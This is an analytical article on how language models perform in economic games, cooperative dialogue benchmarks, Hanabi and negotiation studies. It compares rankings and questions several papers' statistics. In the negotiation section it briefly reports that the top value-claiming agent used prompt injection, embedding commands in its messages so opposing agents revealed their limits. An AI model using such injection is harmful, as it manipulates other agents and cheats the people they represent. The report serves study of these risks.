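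Some of the earlier results are therefore narrower than they seem. For example, MindGames' prisoner's dilemma rewarded only the player with the highest total, so its ratings show who won but not who cooperated successfully.

### GPT-4 in the two repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used these two payoff tables as part of a larger experiment. GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B played 144 two-player games with two options per player. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the rules, the payoffs and the history so far. The options had neutral names such as F and J to avoid hints from the wording.

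A model's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if its partner had played entirely in its favour, so even good play can score below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation scores 0.8, because a player gets the maximum only if it defects while its partner cooperates in every round.

| Family of games | GPT-4 | davinci-003 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | Llama 2 |
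|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win (both prefer the same outcome) | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and its relatives | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.731 |
| Unfair (one side can always win) | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.641 |
| Cyclic (no stable outcome) | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Biased (such as Battle of the Sexes) | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
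| Second-best (both do well by settling for less) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| **Overall** | **0.854** | **0.839** | **0.814** | **0.730** | **0.697** |

GPT-4 came first in every family of games, so a general ranking with GPT-4 on top would have correctly predicted the best player in each family. Its advantage in a single game was much less reliable. Its average lead over Claude 2 was only 0.2 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. If those differences are normally distributed, GPT-4 would do better in about 58% of the games.

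Akata and colleagues also had the models play against simple programs. One defects in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then always cooperates. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after that single defection it defected for the rest of the game. The payoff table gives the result, and what GPT-4 would have earned by continuing to cooperate:

| GPT-4's play | GPT-4 | Partner | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
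| Defects from round 2 (actual) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperates throughout | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 benefited from never forgiving only because the program never retaliated, and the pair did worse overall. Against a partner that defected once and then played tit-for-tat, GPT-4 would have earned 72 points by forgiving but only 50 by never forgiving.

Constant defection is defensible when both players know the number of rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains nothing either, and the same argument works back to the first round. But GPT-4 probably wasn't reasoning this way, because it didn't change its play in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of further rounds. It began to forgive when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

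In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played against a program that took turns, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. It beat the program by 50 points to 35, but each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had also taken turns. Rewording the prompt made no difference.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 if it watched the game as an outsider. When they had it predict the program's move before each of its own choices, it began taking turns in round 5. They also had 195 people play both games against either the original GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with that version, but people's scores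 did not measurably change.

All five models are several generations old, and the harness made them answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so they may make the prediction unprompted, which should help them take turns. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a model that reasons carefully may also find that defecting is to its advantage.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

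Two studies from 2025 tested this with public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas for a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share, so a contribution of 100 points returns 50 to each player, including the contributor. If all four contribute, each ends with 200 points instead of 100, but any one of them could get 250 by keeping their points while the others contribute.

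Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts. These are the shares that cooperated in 100 single-round trials:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

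When they also made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. So o1's lower cooperation does not come only from other differences between the two models.

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but the table doesn't show that reasoning makes models selfish in general. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning. Cooperation hardly fell for Claude, which is the cleanest comparison because both versions are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The company that trained a model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

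Li and Shirado then formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion and had each group play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to count only what a group gained beyond the points it was given. Each contribution creates 100 extra points, and four players make 40 decisions in ten rounds, so the most a group could gain is 4,000. If the points they were given are included, the totals would be about 7,900 and 4,700. The difference is still large, but the ratio falls from more than five to one to less than two to one.

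In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. This must happen if o1 contributes less often, because a player who keeps their points finishes the round exactly 100 points ahead of every contributor. GPT-4o contributed less and less in these groups, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A general ranking that places o1 above GPT-4o for its better reasoning correctly predicts here which model earns more within a group, but it wrongly predicts which groups earn more in total, since groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

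*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a game in which players can enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between two groups and received 20 tokens each. Any tokens they contributed were multiplied by 1.6 and shared within their group. In one of the groups, members could also use a further 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent this way gave the recipient of a reward one token or took three from the target of a punishment.

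A reward therefore leaves the group's total unchanged, and a punishment destroys four tokens. The average payoff per round should be

$$\text{payoff}=40+0.6\,c-4\,p$$

where *c* is the average contribution and *p* the average number of punishment tokens that a player spends. (The published averages fit only if everyone received the further 20 tokens, whichever group they joined.) The last column below uses this formula to estimate how much the players lost through punishment.

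| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Payoff per round | Estimated loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
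| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

Each of the four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the five reasoning models, which agrees with Li and Shirado. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that the models without reasoning also consistently earned more, but GPT-4o mini, which contributed generously and punished a lot, earned less than three of the reasoning models. GPT-4o contributed less than the other three non-reasoning models and still earned the most, because it rarely punished.

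The three o3-mini results also go against the paper's title. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more and earned less because of punishment. This evidence is weak because the high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five.

### Objections to the public goods results

Neither study told the models what to aim for. Li and Shirado asked the model which option it chose and described "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" as uncertain. In a single round, a player should keep their points to maximize their own score but contribute them to help the group. GPT-4o and o1 may have interpreted the task differently. If so, adding a sentence about the goal could change the results more than switching models would. Li and Shirado cite work in which models cooperate once the prompt specifies social preferences.

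Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the results depended on wording by giving Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini a story in place of the plain rules. They also varied the numbers in the game. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. But these two models were among the most extreme of the nine, so they were the least likely to switch between cooperating and defecting.

A more serious problem is that both designs weakened a selfish player's incentive to cooperate now for rewards later. In the repeated version of Li and Shirado's game, the models didn't know how many rounds to expect and saw only the previous round's results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed players the last five rounds but shuffled identities each round, so a player could not return a favour or avoid a known free-rider. Neither design gave a reasoning model much chance to build a lasting partnership, where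 one would expect foresight to help.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices across many such games, without being assigned personalities. Experimenters can therefore adjust a model's level of cooperation to some extent. Capability seems to help when players' interests fully coincide. In Game Arena's Coin Game, where partners share a goal, the 2026 models that were good at chess also tended to do well.

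### Dialogue games with a shared goal

The benchmark clembench offers more data on games with shared goals. In one, a player describes the first of three small pictures made of characters. The other player sees the same pictures, perhaps in another order, and has to pick out the one described. Other games involve guessing words or reproducing a drawing from instructions. As in MindGames' Codenames, success depends on whether one player understands what the other meant. The same model takes every role, so the score measures how well copies of a model work together.

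*clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024) calculates this score by multiplying the share of games a model finishes without breaking the format rules by the quality of its play in those games, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo finished 94.9% of its games with a quality of 61.5, so its score was 58.3.

Models that perform very differently can get similar scores. Claude 3 Haiku finished 80% of its games with a quality of 28, while sheep-duck, a version of Llama 2, finished 41% with a quality of 52. Their final scores were 22.5 and 21.5. On quality alone, sheep-duck would have ranked sixth instead of nineteenth, but that rank would overstate its ability if the games it finished were the easier ones. Quality alone can be very misleading. In an earlier edition, Falcon-40B had a higher quality than GPT-4 after finishing fewer than 1% of its games.

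Beyer and colleagues compared their ranking with LMArena's across 30 models and found a Kendall's tau of 0.65, which means the two rankings order about 82% of model pairs the same way. The tau between LMArena's ranking and average play was 0.60 for the six models in GTBench and 0.53 for the eleven in GENSTRAT. So human votes predict success in cooperative dialogue about as well as they predict success in competitive games, or slightly better.

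HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, agreed much less with clembench. Its tau was 0.39 across 18 models, which means the two ranked about 70% of model pairs in the same order. Beyer and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction, since both clembench and LMArena test models in conversation. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It found that logical reasoning correlates with success in both exam benchmarks and dialogue games, while social and emotional skills correlate more with success in games than in exams.

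The gap between the two correlations may have more mundane explanations. LMArena's voters presumably dislike answers that ignore their instructions, and clembench penalises the same fault heavily, so part of their agreement may reflect rule-following rather than strategy. The comparisons also cover different sets of models, and if HELM's 18 were closer together in ability, that alone would lower their correlation. Chance could also account for the gap, which is only about 1.7 standard errors if one treats the two sets as independent.

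The clembench scores also cover the six models from GTBench, though the versions may differ slightly. Clembench ranks them in the order GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. Only the last two places differ from the ranking in GTBench's competitive games, which gives a Spearman's rho of 0.94, compared with 0.77 between LMArena and GTBench. LMArena voters had placed Llama-2-70B third, but it finished just 7% of its clembench games. Six models are too few for the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 to prove much, but it suggests that cooperative games can predict rankings in competitive ones well, at least among models of very unequal ability.

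Changing the language can also reverse a ranking. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87 for quality at describing pictures in English, and Claude 3 Opus scored 77. But Claude led by 59 to 50 in Turkish and by 52 to 35 in Telugu.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) repeats the comparison with five recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Their ranking in English clembench games correlates with their ranking on LMArena at a tau of 0.60, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond at 0.40, on Humanity's Last Exam at 0.20, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at 0.00. The pattern resembles that of 2024, but five models make only ten pairs, so the steps from 0.60 to 0.40 and from 0.40 to 0.20 each reflect just one pair ordered differently. A random ranking would reach a tau of 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time.

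Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which came third of the five in clembench but 91st on LMArena. If the other four all rank higher on LMArena, both of the pairs that the two rankings order differently include Nemotron. A model can evidently cooperate reliably in these games without writing answers that people prefer.

### Playing with an unfamiliar partner

An agent that negotiates or works with another company's agent can't rely on the shared habits that help copies of one model understand each other. The card game Hanabi is a good test of whether agents can coordinate without those habits. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they must lay out cards of each colour in ascending order, using a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the 1s in a partner's hand. A perfect score is 25.

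*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) first tested teams made up of copies of one model. Across teams of two to five players, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. Teams with one Grok agent and the rest o4-mini were tested next, and they scored between the two. If a mixed team's score were the average of its members' single-model scores, one Grok agent would raise a pair's score to 13.1 points and a five-player team's to 12.0.

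This evidence is preliminary and covers one pair of models, but it gives some support to using rankings to predict how well a team will do. Older programs that learned Hanabi by playing against themselves often did far worse with unfamiliar partners, because they had developed conventions those partners didn't know. Language models were all trained on much the same human text, so they may start with similar conventions. If so, one could choose a partner by its own score and expect the team to benefit.

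But the conventions don't always match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026) describes two strong models failing to coordinate in a small, three-colour version of Hanabi.

The yellow 1 was already on the table, so the second yellow 1 in GPT-5.2's hand was useless. An earlier hint had identified that card as a 1. GPT-5.2 also held a red 1 that the team needed. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint identifying both cards as 1s, expecting GPT-5.2 to infer that it should play the red one because the hint gave new information only about that card.

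GPT-5.2 followed a different convention, common among human players, that a good partner never gives hints about useless cards. It therefore concluded that both 1s were playable and played the older one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that the team lost its only life as a result. Either reading of the hint is reasonable and would have worked if both players had shared it. Two copies of the same model would probably have avoided the mistake, even if that model ranked well below Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

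## Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Unlike partners in Hanabi, a buyer and a seller also compete over the price. Companies such as Walmart, which uses Pactum's software to renegotiate supplier contracts, have already begun to automate these negotiations. If a stronger model reliably gets better terms, a company could use a general ranking to choose its negotiating agent.

### Surplus share and agreement rate

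Suppose again that a seller will accept anything above 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. Negotiators call the range between these limits the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40, is the surplus a deal creates. At a price of 90, the seller gains 30, or 75% of the surplus, and the buyer gains 10. Without a deal, both gain nothing.

An agent's result therefore depends on how often it closes a deal as well as on its price. If the surplus is the same in every negotiation,

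$$\text{share of all available surplus}=\text{agreement rate}\times\text{average share per deal}$$

Here are two invented sellers, each with 100 negotiations:

| Seller | Deals | Average price | Profit per deal | Total profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 50 | 90 | 30 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Flexible | 90 | 80 | 20 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The tough seller gets a better price when it makes a deal but earns less overall. It takes 75% of the surplus but closes only half of its negotiations, so it averages 37.5% per negotiation. The flexible seller takes 50% and closes 90%, so it averages 45%. The tough seller would need to close 60% of its negotiations to match that.

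An agent can gain more from each deal but close fewer deals, so *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports agreement rate, surplus per deal and overall surplus separately. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agents that took the most surplus per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed. But a rejected offer does little harm if the agent can make another. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), specialised statistical programs earned more than both people and language models, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals.

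### Nine models buying and selling for consumers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, across 50 products and five buyer budgets. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

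OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, did worst overall. But o3 closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits as sellers, 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's. GPT-4o-mini, another tough seller, had the highest profit margin per deal but also lost profit by closing too few deals.

A high agreement rate isn't always good, however. One of the five budgets was below the wholesale cost, so a seller should have refused every deal at that budget. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Qwen models closed many deals but sold below cost in 5.8% and 7.9% of their negotiations, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

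To estimate the cost of using a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared pairings on 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller, the discount from the retail price averaged 6.1%. Weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as buyer. Weaker sellers got prices 7% to 14% lower.

The paper describes the second figure as a loss of earnings, but it is a fall in price, and the fall in profit can be much larger. One car in the dataset, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. Applying the average discounts to this car gives:

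| Seller | Buyer | Discount | Price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

The weak buyer pays $842 more, while the weak seller loses $3,034, or 81% of its profit. The setting probably explains much of this imbalance. A buyer who pays the retail price gives up only the 6% discount that a strong buyer would have won, whereas a weak seller can end up selling at cost.

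Zhu and colleagues also combined each model's prices as buyer and seller with its total profit to give a bargaining score. This score had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the exam benchmark MMLU, 0.87 with a mathematics test and 0.80 with the science questions of GPQA. Even if the comparison covered all nine models, the approximate confidence interval for the 0.93 correlation would run from 0.70 to 0.99. The models also vary widely in capability, from GPT-3.5 to o3, which favours a high correlation. Expensive property dominates total profit, since the average payment in the 39 cases was about $1.4 million. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) likewise found that models with higher benchmark scores tended to get better prices, though with exceptions.

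### Claude Opus against Claude Haiku

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in an interview what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each then received an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents traded in a Slack channel without further human input. The company ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run. In two of the runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time.

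Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, so the better prices did not mean fewer deals. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

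The size of the advantage is uncertain. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of about $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The estimates also include only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. Still, sellers and buyers gained about equally here, unlike in the consumer experiment, where the retail price limited how much a weak buyer could lose.

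The people represented by Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and those represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome with Opus and 11 the outcome with Haiku, but that split could easily be chance. A ranking based on people's impressions may therefore not reflect a difference in bargaining skill that shows up in prices. This is only indirect evidence about LMArena's votes, because its voters judge answers rather than deals.

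### GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max

Opus and Haiku come from the same company, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared models both within and across companies, in 9,840 negotiations. A seller produces goods for $30 each, and a retailer resells them for $60. The retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller doesn't. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

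Within OpenAI's line, the stronger model gained in both roles. These are the buyer's shares of the surplus:

| | GPT-5 mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini sells** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Upgrading the buyer from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.2 raises its share by 10.4 points against a weak seller but by only 2.7 against a strong one. Upgrading the seller raises its share by 6.7 points against a weak buyer and by 14.4 against a strong one. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

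The results across companies depend much more on the role. This table combines the matches between the three companies' top models with the matches each played against itself, again as the buyer's share:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

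Against each of the three sellers, Qwen3-Max got the largest share of any buyer and GPT-5.2 got the smallest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally good as sellers. Qwen was far behind them, and Liang and Xu stress that it was the weakest seller. They also report that Gemini took the largest average share as a buyer from other companies' models, 67%. But Gemini's average includes its purchases from Qwen, while Qwen's average excludes matches against itself.

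No single ranking can therefore identify which of these models to choose for both roles. It could still predict which of two models does better when they play both roles equally often. With roles balanced this way, Gemini gets 56% of the surplus to GPT-5.2's 44% and 59% to Qwen's 41%, while GPT-5.2 gets 54% to Qwen's 46%. Gemini succeeded in these negotiations, where its first offer often claimed more than 80% of the surplus, but in poker it folded too readily.

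Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they classify models as flagship, mid-tier or baseline within each company and don't measure whether the three flagships are equally capable. If a general index ranked Qwen3-Max below the other two flagships, that ranking would predict its weaker overall result but not its strength as a buyer.

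A model may not favour the same side in every setting either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes GPT-4o-mini as consistently favouring the buyer, but when it played itself in the supply-chain negotiations, the buyer got only 40%.

Capability had a clearer effect on the total surplus and on costly mistakes. Pairs of flagship copies achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, and pairs of baseline copies 91.0%. In 19.2% of the baseline negotiations, but none of the flagship ones, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, against the prompt's instructions. But the flagship pairs negotiated for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. Once Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for each round of delay, both groups scored about 65%.

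### The same model with different instructions

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini and varied the instructions. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations.

This design can't show the effect of capability, because every entrant has the same place in any general ranking, so the ranking predicts a tie in every match. Any lasting difference between the agents must come from their prompts, and the differences were far larger than chance would produce. In simulations based on earlier results, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time.

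GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as assertiveness and self-interest. Warm agents reached agreement more often but took less for themselves in each deal. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for this, much as the invented flexible seller beat the tough one over 100 negotiations. Dominant agents took more per deal, but in negotiations over several issues the two sides' combined gain was smaller. A later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations*, with over 180,000 negotiations, again linked warmth to better results and dominance to taking a larger share.

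These are correlations between features of prompts and results. Warmth was not assigned at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The agent with the best combined result was instructed to analyse its goals, limits and opponent before talking, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, inserting commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their limits. It ranked in the bottom 4% on opponents' ratings of the experience. A newer model might resist such commands, so this advantage may not last.

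*Project Deal* found no clear effect from telling agents to bargain hard, as some participants had. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who gave it paid $0.56 more, a difference well within chance. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the prompt, but the data don't settle this for buyers. The reported p-value implies an interval for the buyers' difference from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved them as much as Opus did. Asking an agent to haggle hard is also a much smaller intervention than giving it a complete strategy that its author has tested for days.

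Instructions can also change how much an agent expects to gain by waiting. Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each further round. A $100 gain is worth $90 one round later at a factor of 0.9 but only $40 at 0.4, so an agent with the lower factor is more impatient and should concede sooner. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the seller was the impatient side and 26% when the buyer was. That difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point difference from swapping the two models' roles.

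Both agents knew both discount factors, however, so these prompts changed the terms of the game as well as one agent's style. A company that privately tells its own agent to be patient may gain less. In the study's matches between copies of the same model, patience accounts for 90% of the variation in buyer shares that the experimental factors explain, and the model's tier for only 8%. Because neither side in those matches was more capable, these figures don't measure the effect of a capability advantage. All the factors together explain just 15% of the total variation.

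In the consumer experiment, buyers with the largest budget got an average discount almost nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the tightest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can only buy at a large discount. But some models accepted the seller's price as soon as it was within budget, and some revealed a high budget and then paid more than the retail price.

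### Extra software and training

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in business-school negotiations, with and without software modules that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. Their ratings extend the Bradley-Terry method from wins to shares of the surplus and correct for who speaks first and which role each model plays.

Without the modules, GPT-5 clearly led in haggling over a single price, but the top models' results were hard to tell apart in negotiations over several issues. The modules helped weaker models most. In the negotiations over several issues, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th place and Grok 3 Mini from 11th to 8th.

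In a separate test, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer and were scored on the share of the possible joint surplus they achieved. Pairs of trained business students averaged 87%. GPT-5 scored 96% without the modules and 97% with them, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80% to 90%. Without the modules, Opus 4.5, which had out-bargained Haiku in Anthropic's market, was worse than the students at finding terms that suited both sides.

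Special training can go further. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to sell to several possible buyers at once, and compared it with twelve general models of up to a trillion parameters. The general models tended to get either many deals or a large share of each. The trained model closed 82.8% of its negotiations and took 70.0% of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 58% of the total available surplus by the formula above. Like In2AI's small model in MindGames, it was trained for the kind of game used in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would bargain over a lease or a salary.
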